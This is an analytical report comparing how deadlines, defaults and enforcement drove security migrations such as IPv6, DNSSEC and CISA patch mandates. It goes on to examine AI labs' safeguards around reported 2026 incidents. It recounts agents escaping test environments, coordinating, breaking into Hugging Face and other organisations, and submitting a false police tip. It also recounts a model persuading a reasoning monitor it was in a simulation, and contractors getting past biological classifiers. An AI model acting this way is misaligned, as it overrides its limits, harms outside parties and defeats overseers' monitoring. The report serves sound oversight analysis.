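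A purchasing rule did little better. OMB had advised agencies since 2005 to buy only equipment that worked with IPv6, but when TIGTA examined 12 IRS purchases, it found that staff had not properly completed or submitted the paperwork for eight. The auditors picked the 12 themselves from more than 7,000, so the proportion may not be typical. The IRS procurement office replied that other offices were responsible for the paperwork, but the auditors found that procurement staff filled it in.

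The Defense Department had started moving to IPv6 earlier and stopped twice. According to GAO's *Internet Protocol Version 6* (2020), it abandoned an effort begun around 2003 because of security risks and a shortage of trained staff, and later abandoned another begun after OMB's 2010 guidance. A third attempt had 18 tasks due before March 2020, and the department finished six. Officials told GAO that the dates had seemed reasonable until they started the work. The department had not inventoried its equipment, estimated the cost or analysed the risks beforehand.

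When the 80 per cent deadline passed in September 2025, no agency had announced meeting it. *If Not Now, When?*, an HSToday article by a former co-chair of the federal IPv6 task force, notes this and concludes that agencies fell well short. The lack of announcements is indirect evidence, but the IRS figures make the conclusion plausible. The causes the article lists include old systems, tight budgets and the lack of any real consequence for missing the date.

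Goldberg and Voci nevertheless cite IPv6 as a technology that federal leadership and purchasing spread through industry. Federal demand may have encouraged some suppliers, but the former co-chair blames weak customer demand for incomplete IPv6 support in many products. Commercial networks also had their own reasons to adopt IPv6, such as lower costs.

### Signing the government's internet addresses

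The domain name system turns a name such as nasa.gov into a numerical address. In August 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky presented a practical way to plant false entries in it, which could send visitors to an impostor's site. DNSSEC, a standard published in 2005, prevents this by adding digital signatures to the entries. Also in August 2008, OMB (2008) told federal agencies to sign all their .gov domains by December 2009.

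Most agencies missed the compulsory DNSSEC deadline, even though they had a demonstration and an available fix. A DNSSEC supplier checked 360 agencies just after the deadline and found that 20 per cent had signed their domains, according to The Register's *80% of fed sites miss DNS Security deadline* (2010). In August 2011 the figure for federal websites was 23 per cent. The official who managed the .gov domain said in Nextgov's *Most federal websites fail to install add-ons for thwarting site redirects* (2011) that the government had not applied the compliance part "very stringently".

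By then the government had begun to check. A team of volunteers from several agencies first met in April 2011, and soon afterwards the Department of Homeland Security started scanning federal domains. It sent weekly reports to the people who ran them and monthly reports to each agency's chief information officer. *Progress of DNS Security Deployment in the Federal Government* (Rose, 2012) reports that 910 federal domains, or 54 per cent, were signed by late March 2012.

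Agencies also made fewer mistakes. In a month of scans in spring 2011, before the reports began, NIST researchers found 72 errors that would have made a signed domain unreachable for anyone who checked its signatures. A year later they found 15, although many more domains were signed. The average time agencies took to replace expired signatures fell from six days to two.

The reports were probably not the only cause. The team also offered free training and a private mailing list, and agencies were closing unneeded domains, which raised the signed share without any new signatures. Rose worked for NIST, which helped lead the team. Still, the requirement had little effect on agencies for more than a year after its deadline, and most of the progress came after officials started seeing their own results every month.

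The mandate also caused at least one failure. In January 2012 customers of the internet provider Comcast could not reach nasa.gov because NASA had made a mistake changing its signing key. Comcast was the only major American provider that checked signatures for all its customers, so the mistake went unnoticed elsewhere. Because so few providers checked signatures, a correctly signed domain protected few people, and agencies gained little by signing early.

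### Repair dates for flaws under attack

CISA's directive of November 2021 produced better results. It listed software flaws that attackers were already trying to exploit and gave civilian federal agencies a deadline for fixing each one, usually between one week and six months away. A flaw is therefore listed only after an attack somewhere, but agencies must fix it even if they weren't attacked themselves.

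In *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, Edwards (2024), who works for the security-ratings company Bitsight, used internet scans of more than a million organisations. The scans covered about a fifth of the flaws listed in the catalog. Organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a listed flaw and 621 days to fix an unlisted one. Part of the gap exists because listed flaws are more serious. Organisations still fixed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast when they were listed, but listing made almost no difference for flaws of medium severity.

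Comparing federal agencies with other organisations is a better test of the mandate, because all of them could read the list but only the agencies had to fix the flaws on it by the deadline. Overall, organisations met the deadline for 40 per cent of listed flaws. Federal agencies were 63 per cent more likely than others to meet it, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week limit, agencies fixed 53.6 per cent on time, compared with 34.2 per cent for other organisations.

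CISA's own figures also show the bound agencies doing better. Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley report in *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000, What Does That Mean* that the share of listed flaws left open for 45 days or more fell by 72 per cent at those agencies, and by 31 per cent at state and local governments and infrastructure companies that used CISA's scanning service voluntarily. Neither comparison is an experiment, since federal agencies differ from other organisations in staff and money, but the two data sets have different weaknesses and point in the same direction.

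The directive achieved this even though, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes, it required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise missed dates. CISA could also find many of the unfixed systems itself by scanning. An agency could usually install a patch without waiting for anyone else, whereas the IRS had to consider everyone who connected to its systems.

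Even so, deadlines do not give organisations more staff to fix flaws. Verizon's yearly breach study of more than 13,000 organisations found that they completely fixed 26 per cent of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. The median number of listed flaws each faced rose from 11 to 16, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. In June 2026, CISA replaced the directive with one that shortens the time limit to three days for the most dangerous flaws and lets agencies postpone less dangerous ones. CISA (2026) cited the speed of AI-assisted attacks as one reason for urgency.

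### Breach notification and mandated spending

Since 2003, when California's law took effect, American states have required firms to tell people when a breach exposes their personal data. These laws apply only after an incident, but they can change behaviour beforehand by making a breach more expensive for the firm. For the hypothetical firm in the earlier example, the safeguard would pay for itself only if notification tripled the firm's own share of the loss, from $20 million to $60 million.

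The measured effects are modest. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) compared identity-theft reports from 2002 to 2009 across states that adopted disclosure laws at different times. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 per cent. Some or all of that reduction may have come from people watching their accounts after hearing that a firm had lost their data, rather than from better security.

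Raviv Murciano-Goroff (2019) measured firms' behaviour directly by checking how up to date their web server software was. Firms subject to notification laws ran slightly newer versions. Server software is only one part of a firm's security, but it is visible from outside and easy to update, so a firm that had become much more careful would probably keep it current.

Mandating security investment may reduce the benefit of making it early. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) found that American healthcare organisations that invested in security before a breach had fewer later failures than those that invested in response to one. But the benefit of investing early was smaller where outside pressure had prompted it.

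One explanation is that organisations under a mandate buy whatever satisfies the rule. vtrandy gives an example from the payment-card industry, where a company can pass an audit by installing a filter in front of its website even if the website still has the flaw the filter is meant to guard against. Another is that organisations that act unprompted are better run in general. A mandate would then look less effective than it is, because it brings in the organisations least able to spend the money well.

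### The levers across the four migrations

The table shows which levers were present in each of the four migrations. "Moved" means that adoption rose afterwards, whether or not the lever caused the rise.

| Lever | SHA-1 | Year 2000 | Post-quantum | Memory-safe languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Yes; moved once browser makers set one | Yes; moved | Yes; too early to judge | Voluntary; no measured movement |
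| Gatekeeper | Yes; moved | Yes, such as auditors and bank examiners; moved | Yes; encryption moved, signatures have not yet | Only within single companies; Android moved |
| Default | No | No | Yes for encryption; moved fast | Only for new code at some companies; Android moved |
| Demonstration | Yes; it helped stop an extension | Yes, in firms' own tests; effect unclear | No real key broken; lower estimates moved deadlines | Yes, many; mostly patches |
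| Disclosure | Public tests of websites; moved | Yes; moved | Little so far | Requested; nobody counted |
| Purchasing rule | None that mattered | Yes, in customers' contracts; moved | Proposed; too early to judge | No binding rule |
| Liability | No | Yes; moved, with some excess | No | No |

The evidence suggests that a deadline works when someone enforces it. Most websites ignored NIST's ban on SHA-1 but responded to the browser makers' deadlines. DNSSEC is a cleaner comparison because the agencies and the requirement stayed the same, and the main change was that someone began to check. In the two federal programmes that made progress, enforcement required a reliable count but not heavy punishment. Anyone can scan for an unsigned domain or an unpatched public server, but the IRS did not know how many devices it had to move. It reported 186,675 in March 2024, while TIGTA counted 165,251.

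Safeguards spread faster when software turned them on by default than when they relied on deadlines or advice. Post-quantum encryption covered most human traffic to Cloudflare within fourteen months of the first standards. Sixteen months after OMB's DNSSEC order, Rose found that agencies had signed fewer than 30 per cent of their domains. The most widely used software for running those domains left DNSSEC off unless an administrator configured it by hand. Turning it on for everyone would have been risky, because a mistake could make a domain unreachable. Defaults suit changes that fail harmlessly, as post-quantum encryption does in browsers, but many safeguards cause harm when they fail.

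The table cannot show how much each lever contributed. The Year 2000 repairs had nearly all of them, and liability appears only there, so its effect cannot be separated from the rest. Gatekeepers also choose which migrations to force, so the browser makers' apparent power over SHA-1 may be partly due to the migration having become easy.

These four cases were hand-picked, so they are also weak evidence of how often mandates and disclosure rules fail. Deadlines that everyone ignored are easy to forget, and omitting them makes deadlines look more effective than they are. A complete list would include the Defense Department's two halted IPv6 efforts and many failures that no auditor examined.

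## What AI labs left unprotected before July 2026, and what they changed after

Unlike the federal agencies that missed deadlines for installing required technology, AI labs were under no order to adopt safeguards. But they had already built several that would have limited their failures of July 2026. They used these safeguards on the products they sold but left them out of some of their own tests. That month, during internal cybersecurity testing, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

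### The warnings at OpenAI

The table is based on OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or systems noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and unauthorised internet access | Evaluations continued |
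| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 4–5 July | An internal service crashed, and responders found signs of a takeover at administrator level | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in, which had happened between 11 and 13 July | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data |
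| 19 July | Another alert led responders to the same evaluation | Began shutting the evaluation down |
| 20 July | Investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

The June responders had identified the right evaluation two weeks before the breach. In July, however, OpenAI says the leaders handling the crash did not realise that agents had been exchanging messages, or why that mattered, although an internal team had seen it happen in May. They treated the crash as an ordinary security flaw, closed the hole they had found and reported it to the software's maker. Fixing one flaw was not enough, as is also true for software makers who patch memory errors one at a time, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

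OpenAI's technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary, published the same day, says they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### Protections that customers had and the tests lacked

OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards, because testers can't measure how well a model can hack while filters refuse or block hacking. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes a missing safeguard that would not have interfered with the measurement. Chain-of-thought monitors are programs that read the reasoning a model writes down as it works and flag signs of misconduct, and they can watch a model without restricting it. OpenAI already ran them on many of its largest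 training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these hacking evaluations.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The monitors in place in early July would probably have done worse, because the company has since used its investigation to improve their detection of this kind of behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. The people who received the June alert understood where it came from and let the evaluation run.

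After the incident, OpenAI ran the evaluation with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also tested a second model, which it already offers to customers, that reviews risky actions before they happen. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, but says the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

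The choice of tasks was another weakness. The evaluation's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. When OpenAI checked, it found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Agents that could not find a legitimate answer looked for an illegitimate one. Testers could have confirmed in advance that each task had a solution. This would have been better than removing every unsolved task, because some may be solvable but hard, and those are the tasks that show progress.

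### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents by the next day. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment supplied by an outside partner, Irregular, and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest incident dated from April. In the worst, Claude got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

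In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access that its search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, so the problem began at least three months earlier than the company had first reported. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, most of them unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case of similar severity.

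OpenAI's models had exploited unknown flaws to get out. Claude did not have to, because the partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although Claude's instructions said it was not. According to Anthropic, a few ordinary measures might have prevented the incidents. The company and its partner could have checked every route to the internet before starting, watched the logs in real time, and told the model which systems it was allowed to attack.

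Anthropic was not ignoring security. From early April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and had restricted access to customer data and to the files that make up its trained models. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that "what this work missed was evaluations", above all those run by outsiders. It had mostly reviewed a sample of evaluation records after the fact.

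The gap fits the economics of externalities. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests ran on separate machines that could not reach its customer data or sensitive systems, so a failure mainly threatened other people. The explanation works less well for OpenAI, which left its evaluations unmonitored even though it had much to lose itself. Its agents also attacked the company's own network and read 956 stored secrets.

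Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that live access was standard in the institute's cybersecurity tests at the time and no longer is. METR (2026) scanned its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

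### What the labs adopted, and when

| Date in 2026 | Lab | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI | Blocked the evaluation, cut research machines' outside connections and moved their work into stronger isolation |
| 23 July | Anthropic | Stopped all cybersecurity evaluations |
| 25 July | OpenAI | Stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible |
| By 26 August | OpenAI | Paused reinforcement learning, in which models earn rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models meant for release; moved staff to security and safety; required monitoring; set a 30-minute rule for severe alerts |
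| By 31 August | Anthropic | Paused higher-risk training for several weeks; added a monitor that blocks escape attempts; strengthened isolation; wrote rules for outside testers |
| 9 October | Anthropic | Announced that it had switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations |

OpenAI now expects staff on duty to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have mattered most on 27 June, when the responders established that the alert was real and then used their judgement about whether to stop. Anthropic's monitor also removes the delay, since it blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person.

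OpenAI now requires monitoring for training and evaluations in which a model uses tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. Anthropic's rules for outside testers are closely matched to its own failures. Tests have no internet connection by default, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. They must confirm that the task can be solved and tell the model what is off limits. To avoid an incident, they must also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins.

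These changes took weeks, while the web took a decade to stop using SHA-1. Each lab could secure its own tests without waiting for a rival, a customer or a standards body, and Anthropic could require anyone testing its unreleased models to follow its rules. The labs therefore can't blame a coordination problem for not making these changes before July.

The incident was only part of the reason for the changes. OpenAI says that it was also responding to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model, and that many of its methods for correcting models' behaviour were in development well before July. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold at the end of August, which it said was significantly hurting its research. Axios wrote of the two labs in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that "neither is stopping".

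### How far the fixes reached

On 9 October Anthropic published further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Models had run commands on a server through a basic flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed a fee or an access token to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the US. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the earlier ones.

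In the best-documented case, which did not involve hacking, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a false tip saying it might have information. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The police website marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, nearly twelve weeks after the model sent it.

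The tip shows how closely the August fixes were tailored to the first incidents, though it predates the fixes and so cannot show that they failed. The August rules cut off internet access by default for cybersecurity tests, but other internal evaluations kept live access until the October cases came to light. OpenAI's monitoring rule is also narrow, because it covers the most capable models, while much less capable ones can fill in a web form. Certificate issuers made a similarly narrow fix when they moved from MD5 to SHA-1.

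Some of the new monitors can also be misled by what a model writes. When Anthropic tested its safeguards against the incidents it had already found, the monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the case that worried the company most, in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site and 15 real systems installed it. The model had kept writing that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic found that this reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. A lab that requires monitoring therefore still has to check whether its monitor relies on the model's own account of its actions.

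### Did the labs wait, or did they not see the danger?

Much of the record suggests that the labs waited for an incident, although they were already using the safeguards elsewhere. OpenAI's staff saw unauthorised internet access about six weeks before the breach. Anthropic searched its existing records because another firm had an incident, and found three incidents within a day. It learned about its own exposure from another firm's loss, as Gordon and Loeb's wait-and-see firms do.

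There is also good evidence for ignorance as an explanation. OpenAI had sealed its tests, but its models got out through flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI described the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, so the responders had no precedent. Anthropic had assumed that a test with made-up targets carried little risk, and it kept misjudging the problem even after it had the records. On 30 July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had believed it was in a simulation. It then reran the worst case with clearer signs that the targets were real, and Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. By 9 September Anthropic had concluded that its models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them carry on.

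Both accounts are partly right, because they fit different safeguards. Specialists knew before July 2026 that a test meant to be sealed had to be secure and that somebody should read the logs, yet the labs lacked these protections where they mattered most. Few people had planned for agents on separate tasks to find one another and pool their work, and a lab could hardly have postponed a defence against something it had not imagined. The June decision falls between these cases, because the responders knew enough to stop the evaluation but had no rule requiring them to stop when they did not understand what they were seeing.

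If the labs had deliberately waited, someone would have weighed the burden of monitoring the tests and decided against it. Neither lab describes this happening, but the labs wrote their own accounts, and outsiders have had trouble checking them.

### Complaints about the outside investigations

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent AI safety group, to examine the incident, and they produced a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes the attack but not the May sighting, the June alert or the response to the crash, which would show why people did not act. The public has only OpenAI's account of those events.

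*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's technical report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning and including nothing about what the company's employees were thinking. The models' reasoning would help explain the attack, but the employees' thinking matters more for understanding the delay, since it would show whether the on-call staff in June thought the activity was harmless, felt pressure to finish the evaluation or lacked the authority to end it.

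Anthropic faced similar complaints from Congress. US Representative Casar (2026) wrote on 2 September that the company had withheld its logs and had not fully answered most of the questions in an earlier letter. One was whether the three incidents were the only ones, and a week later Anthropic disclosed a fourth. Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed odd network traffic before 23 July, and said nothing suggested that the company's own systems would have caught the incidents. A congressional letter does not oblige a company to reply, unlike the subpoena that the Alabama attorney general sent OpenAI in August. European reporting rules may be of little help, since The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that they may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the work in the breach.

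The terms for outside reviewers have since improved, at least at Anthropic. When METR reviewed part of the company's August risk report, it worked from that document alone, and Anthropic could redact or veto the result. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but readers have to take this on trust. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic agreed in October to give METR the kind of access to internal systems that Anthropic's employees have. For the four hacking incidents, METR's agreement covers records from outside the period in which they happened and lets employees share confidential information. Investigators with that access could find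 out whether anybody had noticed the open connection before July. Redwood and METR could not do the same for OpenAI's warnings with a window of one week.

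## AI safeguards adopted before harm occurred

The labs had acted earlier on biological weapons. By the summer of 2025, a year before their models broke into other organisations' systems, Anthropic and OpenAI had added protections against an untrained person building such a weapon with an AI model's help, though this harm had no known victims. They did so under their safety frameworks, published policies that tie a lab's safeguards to what its models can do.

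### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind these frameworks, described it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) as a developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability. If the developer needs time to add them, it promises to delay releasing the model or developing it further. Labs usually call the level of ability that triggers the promise a capability threshold.

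In Karnofsky's main example, the threshold is a model whose advice could give an amateur a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may offer such a model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice. The developer must also keep terrorists from stealing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep a copy of it.

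People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on an if-then commitment, because those who think the danger is far off, or will never come, expect to pay for little more than the tests. In 2014 the certificate issuers told Google that a practical attack on SHA-1 was unlikely before 2018. With an if-then commitment, Google and the issuers would only have had to agree on how cheap an attack must become before everyone switched away from SHA-1.

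A lab can also plan backwards from a threshold. Anthropic has said that several of its teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of finishing the next set of safeguards in time.

### Tests that can only rule out danger

The ideal test of Karnofsky's threshold would compare amateurs who have money, equipment and the model with amateurs who have only the money and equipment, to see who could build a weapon. Nobody can run this test, because it would produce weapons. Researchers can instead have volunteers do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but that is slow and expensive. They can also have a human expert play the part of the model to learn where amateurs need help. Most tests in use are much simpler, such as asking the model questions about biology.

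The simple tests are deliberately easier than the tasks they stand in for. A model that answers biology questions badly could hardly replace an expert adviser, so a low score is good evidence that it falls below the threshold. A high score is much weaker evidence that a model exceeds the threshold, because guiding an amateur through months of failed experiments is harder than answering questions. Once models began to do well on the simple tests, labs could no longer use them to show that a model was safe, but they still had no proof that it was dangerous.

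Tests can also underestimate a model that needs better instructions or tools to show an ability, or overestimate one that has memorised similar questions. Karnofsky proposes that the developer leave a buffer by adding the safeguards when tests suggest that a model is getting close to the threshold.

### Two decisions without proof

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains how the company's Responsible Scaling Policy dealt with this uncertainty. The policy required stronger protections if a model reached a threshold, or if Anthropic could not yet show that the model was far enough below it. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

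Anthropic had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet to be safely below the capability level that required stronger protections, but it expected that the next model might not be and began preparing. Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of the weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic released it with the stronger protections in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company had not determined whether the model needed them and might remove them if it concluded that the model did not.

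The main protection was a set of classifiers, AI models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to protect the model weights. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The weights are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out at that speed, which gives the company a chance to notice.

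The classifiers needed what Anthropic called a moderate amount of extra computing, and they blocked some legitimate requests. Outsiders could check them to some extent, since Anthropic paid invited researchers to look for ways past them. The security controls were harder for outsiders to judge. Earlier that month Anthropic had also narrowed the standard for these controls so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

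OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on the web. The company said in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but would apply the safeguards for that level of capability anyway. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reports that the model answered four of ten questions correctly on one hard biology test, where its predecessor o3 had averaged 1.5.

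*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that the model did about as well as o3 across OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities. If so, OpenAI's caution had increased more than the model's ability. OpenAI conceded in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments rest on assumptions that are hard to test. The LessWrong analysis also notes that OpenAI was, for the first time, calling a model safe because of its safeguards and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities. Outsiders will find that claim harder to check because they have to try to break the safeguards.

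These two decisions are the best evidence that AI labs can act before harm. Nobody had been hurt, and no public demonstration had forced the companies to act. But neither company had to give up a launch. OpenAI has since made the precaution routine. According to its *GPT-5.6 August Update*, OpenAI treated the models it released to ChatGPT users in August 2026 as highly capable in both biology and cybersecurity.

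### Holding back Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) described a "striking leap" on many tests, and the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic gave it only to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical systems (Anthropic, 2026). rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company held the model back from general release until safeguards for a later model, Claude Fable 5, were ready.

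Anthropic held its best model back from general sale for up to eleven weeks. After that, its safeguards also affected some customers. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a biology request, a less capable model answers instead, so some researchers with harmless questions get worse answers. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic says it accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic.

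The restriction does not seem to have come from a capability threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. As of July 2026, its thresholds covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research. Anthropic assessed hacking under a separate framework, which it wrote to comply with the law. So executives can show restraint when their policy does not require it, but outsiders then have no written commitment to hold them to.

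The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few contractors at outside data-labelling firms also got around the restriction by exploiting a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. They had access to Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers for roughly two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off the access within 90 minutes.

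Keeping a model from the public also leaves the risk from the lab's own use of it, and the July 2026 incidents happened during testing. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic uses internally but does not plan to sell, and that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic may be withholding it for commercial reasons as well as for safety.

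### A cancelled release and a late training run

The two costliest decisions came after July 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

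Losing a planned release set OpenAI back only briefly, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI had set the standard and run the tests itself, so outsiders could not tell how far short the model fell or whether earlier models would have passed.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. METR might be able to confirm that the training has not started, because Anthropic agreed in October to give it access to internal systems.

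The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is probably this small largely because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay and other labs have not stopped. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, so the exact number deserves little weight. It also leaves out the security work that the delay was meant to allow, which could be worth having even if the next model arrives almost as soon.

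Neither decision is good evidence that labs will make large sacrifices unprompted. Even if no single incident caused Anthropic's delay, the company had spent the autumn disclosing failures in its security. Before July 2026, labs had added filters and limited who could use a model, but the known pauses in training all came afterwards. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a commentator known as Roon, who welcomed the August pauses but hoped that next time labs would act before their models got out of control.

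### Rewriting the thresholds

A lab that writes its own safety framework can change it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after finding that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the "critical" threshold for hacking. Under the version Karnofsky described in 2024, OpenAI could not develop a model further if it was still rated critical after safeguards. OpenAI presented the rewrite as part of a general tightening and kept a significant share of its Astra and cybersecurity research on hold until the work could meet a stricter security standard. Still, OpenAI was changing the rule just as the rule was about to apply, and outsiders had to trust that the new one would be as strict.

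Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy by July 2026, five of them since February. Some of the changes were small. In 2024 it admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse (Anthropic, 2026).

In May 2026, Anthropic made a more serious change to its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make such weapons. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August risk report says that its models may significantly help people trying to do this but do not meet the new threshold. Read literally, the old wording might have covered those models. Anthropic says it revised the threshold to track the danger more closely.

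Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects labs to keep changing or working around their thresholds when a model crosses one but seems harmless. Mowshowitz also expects labs to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds miss, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions. The objection is that people in a hurry to release a product are good at finding reasons a rule should not apply. Mowshowitz accepts that labs must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but wants them to make some real sacrifice first.

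*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong essay, makes a similar argument. Someone writing a commitment in 2020 might have promised to stop development if a model seemed to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done so, and development has continued. No lab broke this promise, because none had made it. But a danger that sounds alarming years ahead can seem ordinary when it arrives, which is the main reason to commit in advance.

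Anthropic's largest revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, replaced much of it with published safety goals and regular risk reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the revision broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The new policy also made Anthropic disclose more. Mowshowitz had doubted that the risk reports would be useful but changed position after reading the August report, which revealed several embarrassing failures that Anthropic could have kept quiet.

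### Eleven months without the filters

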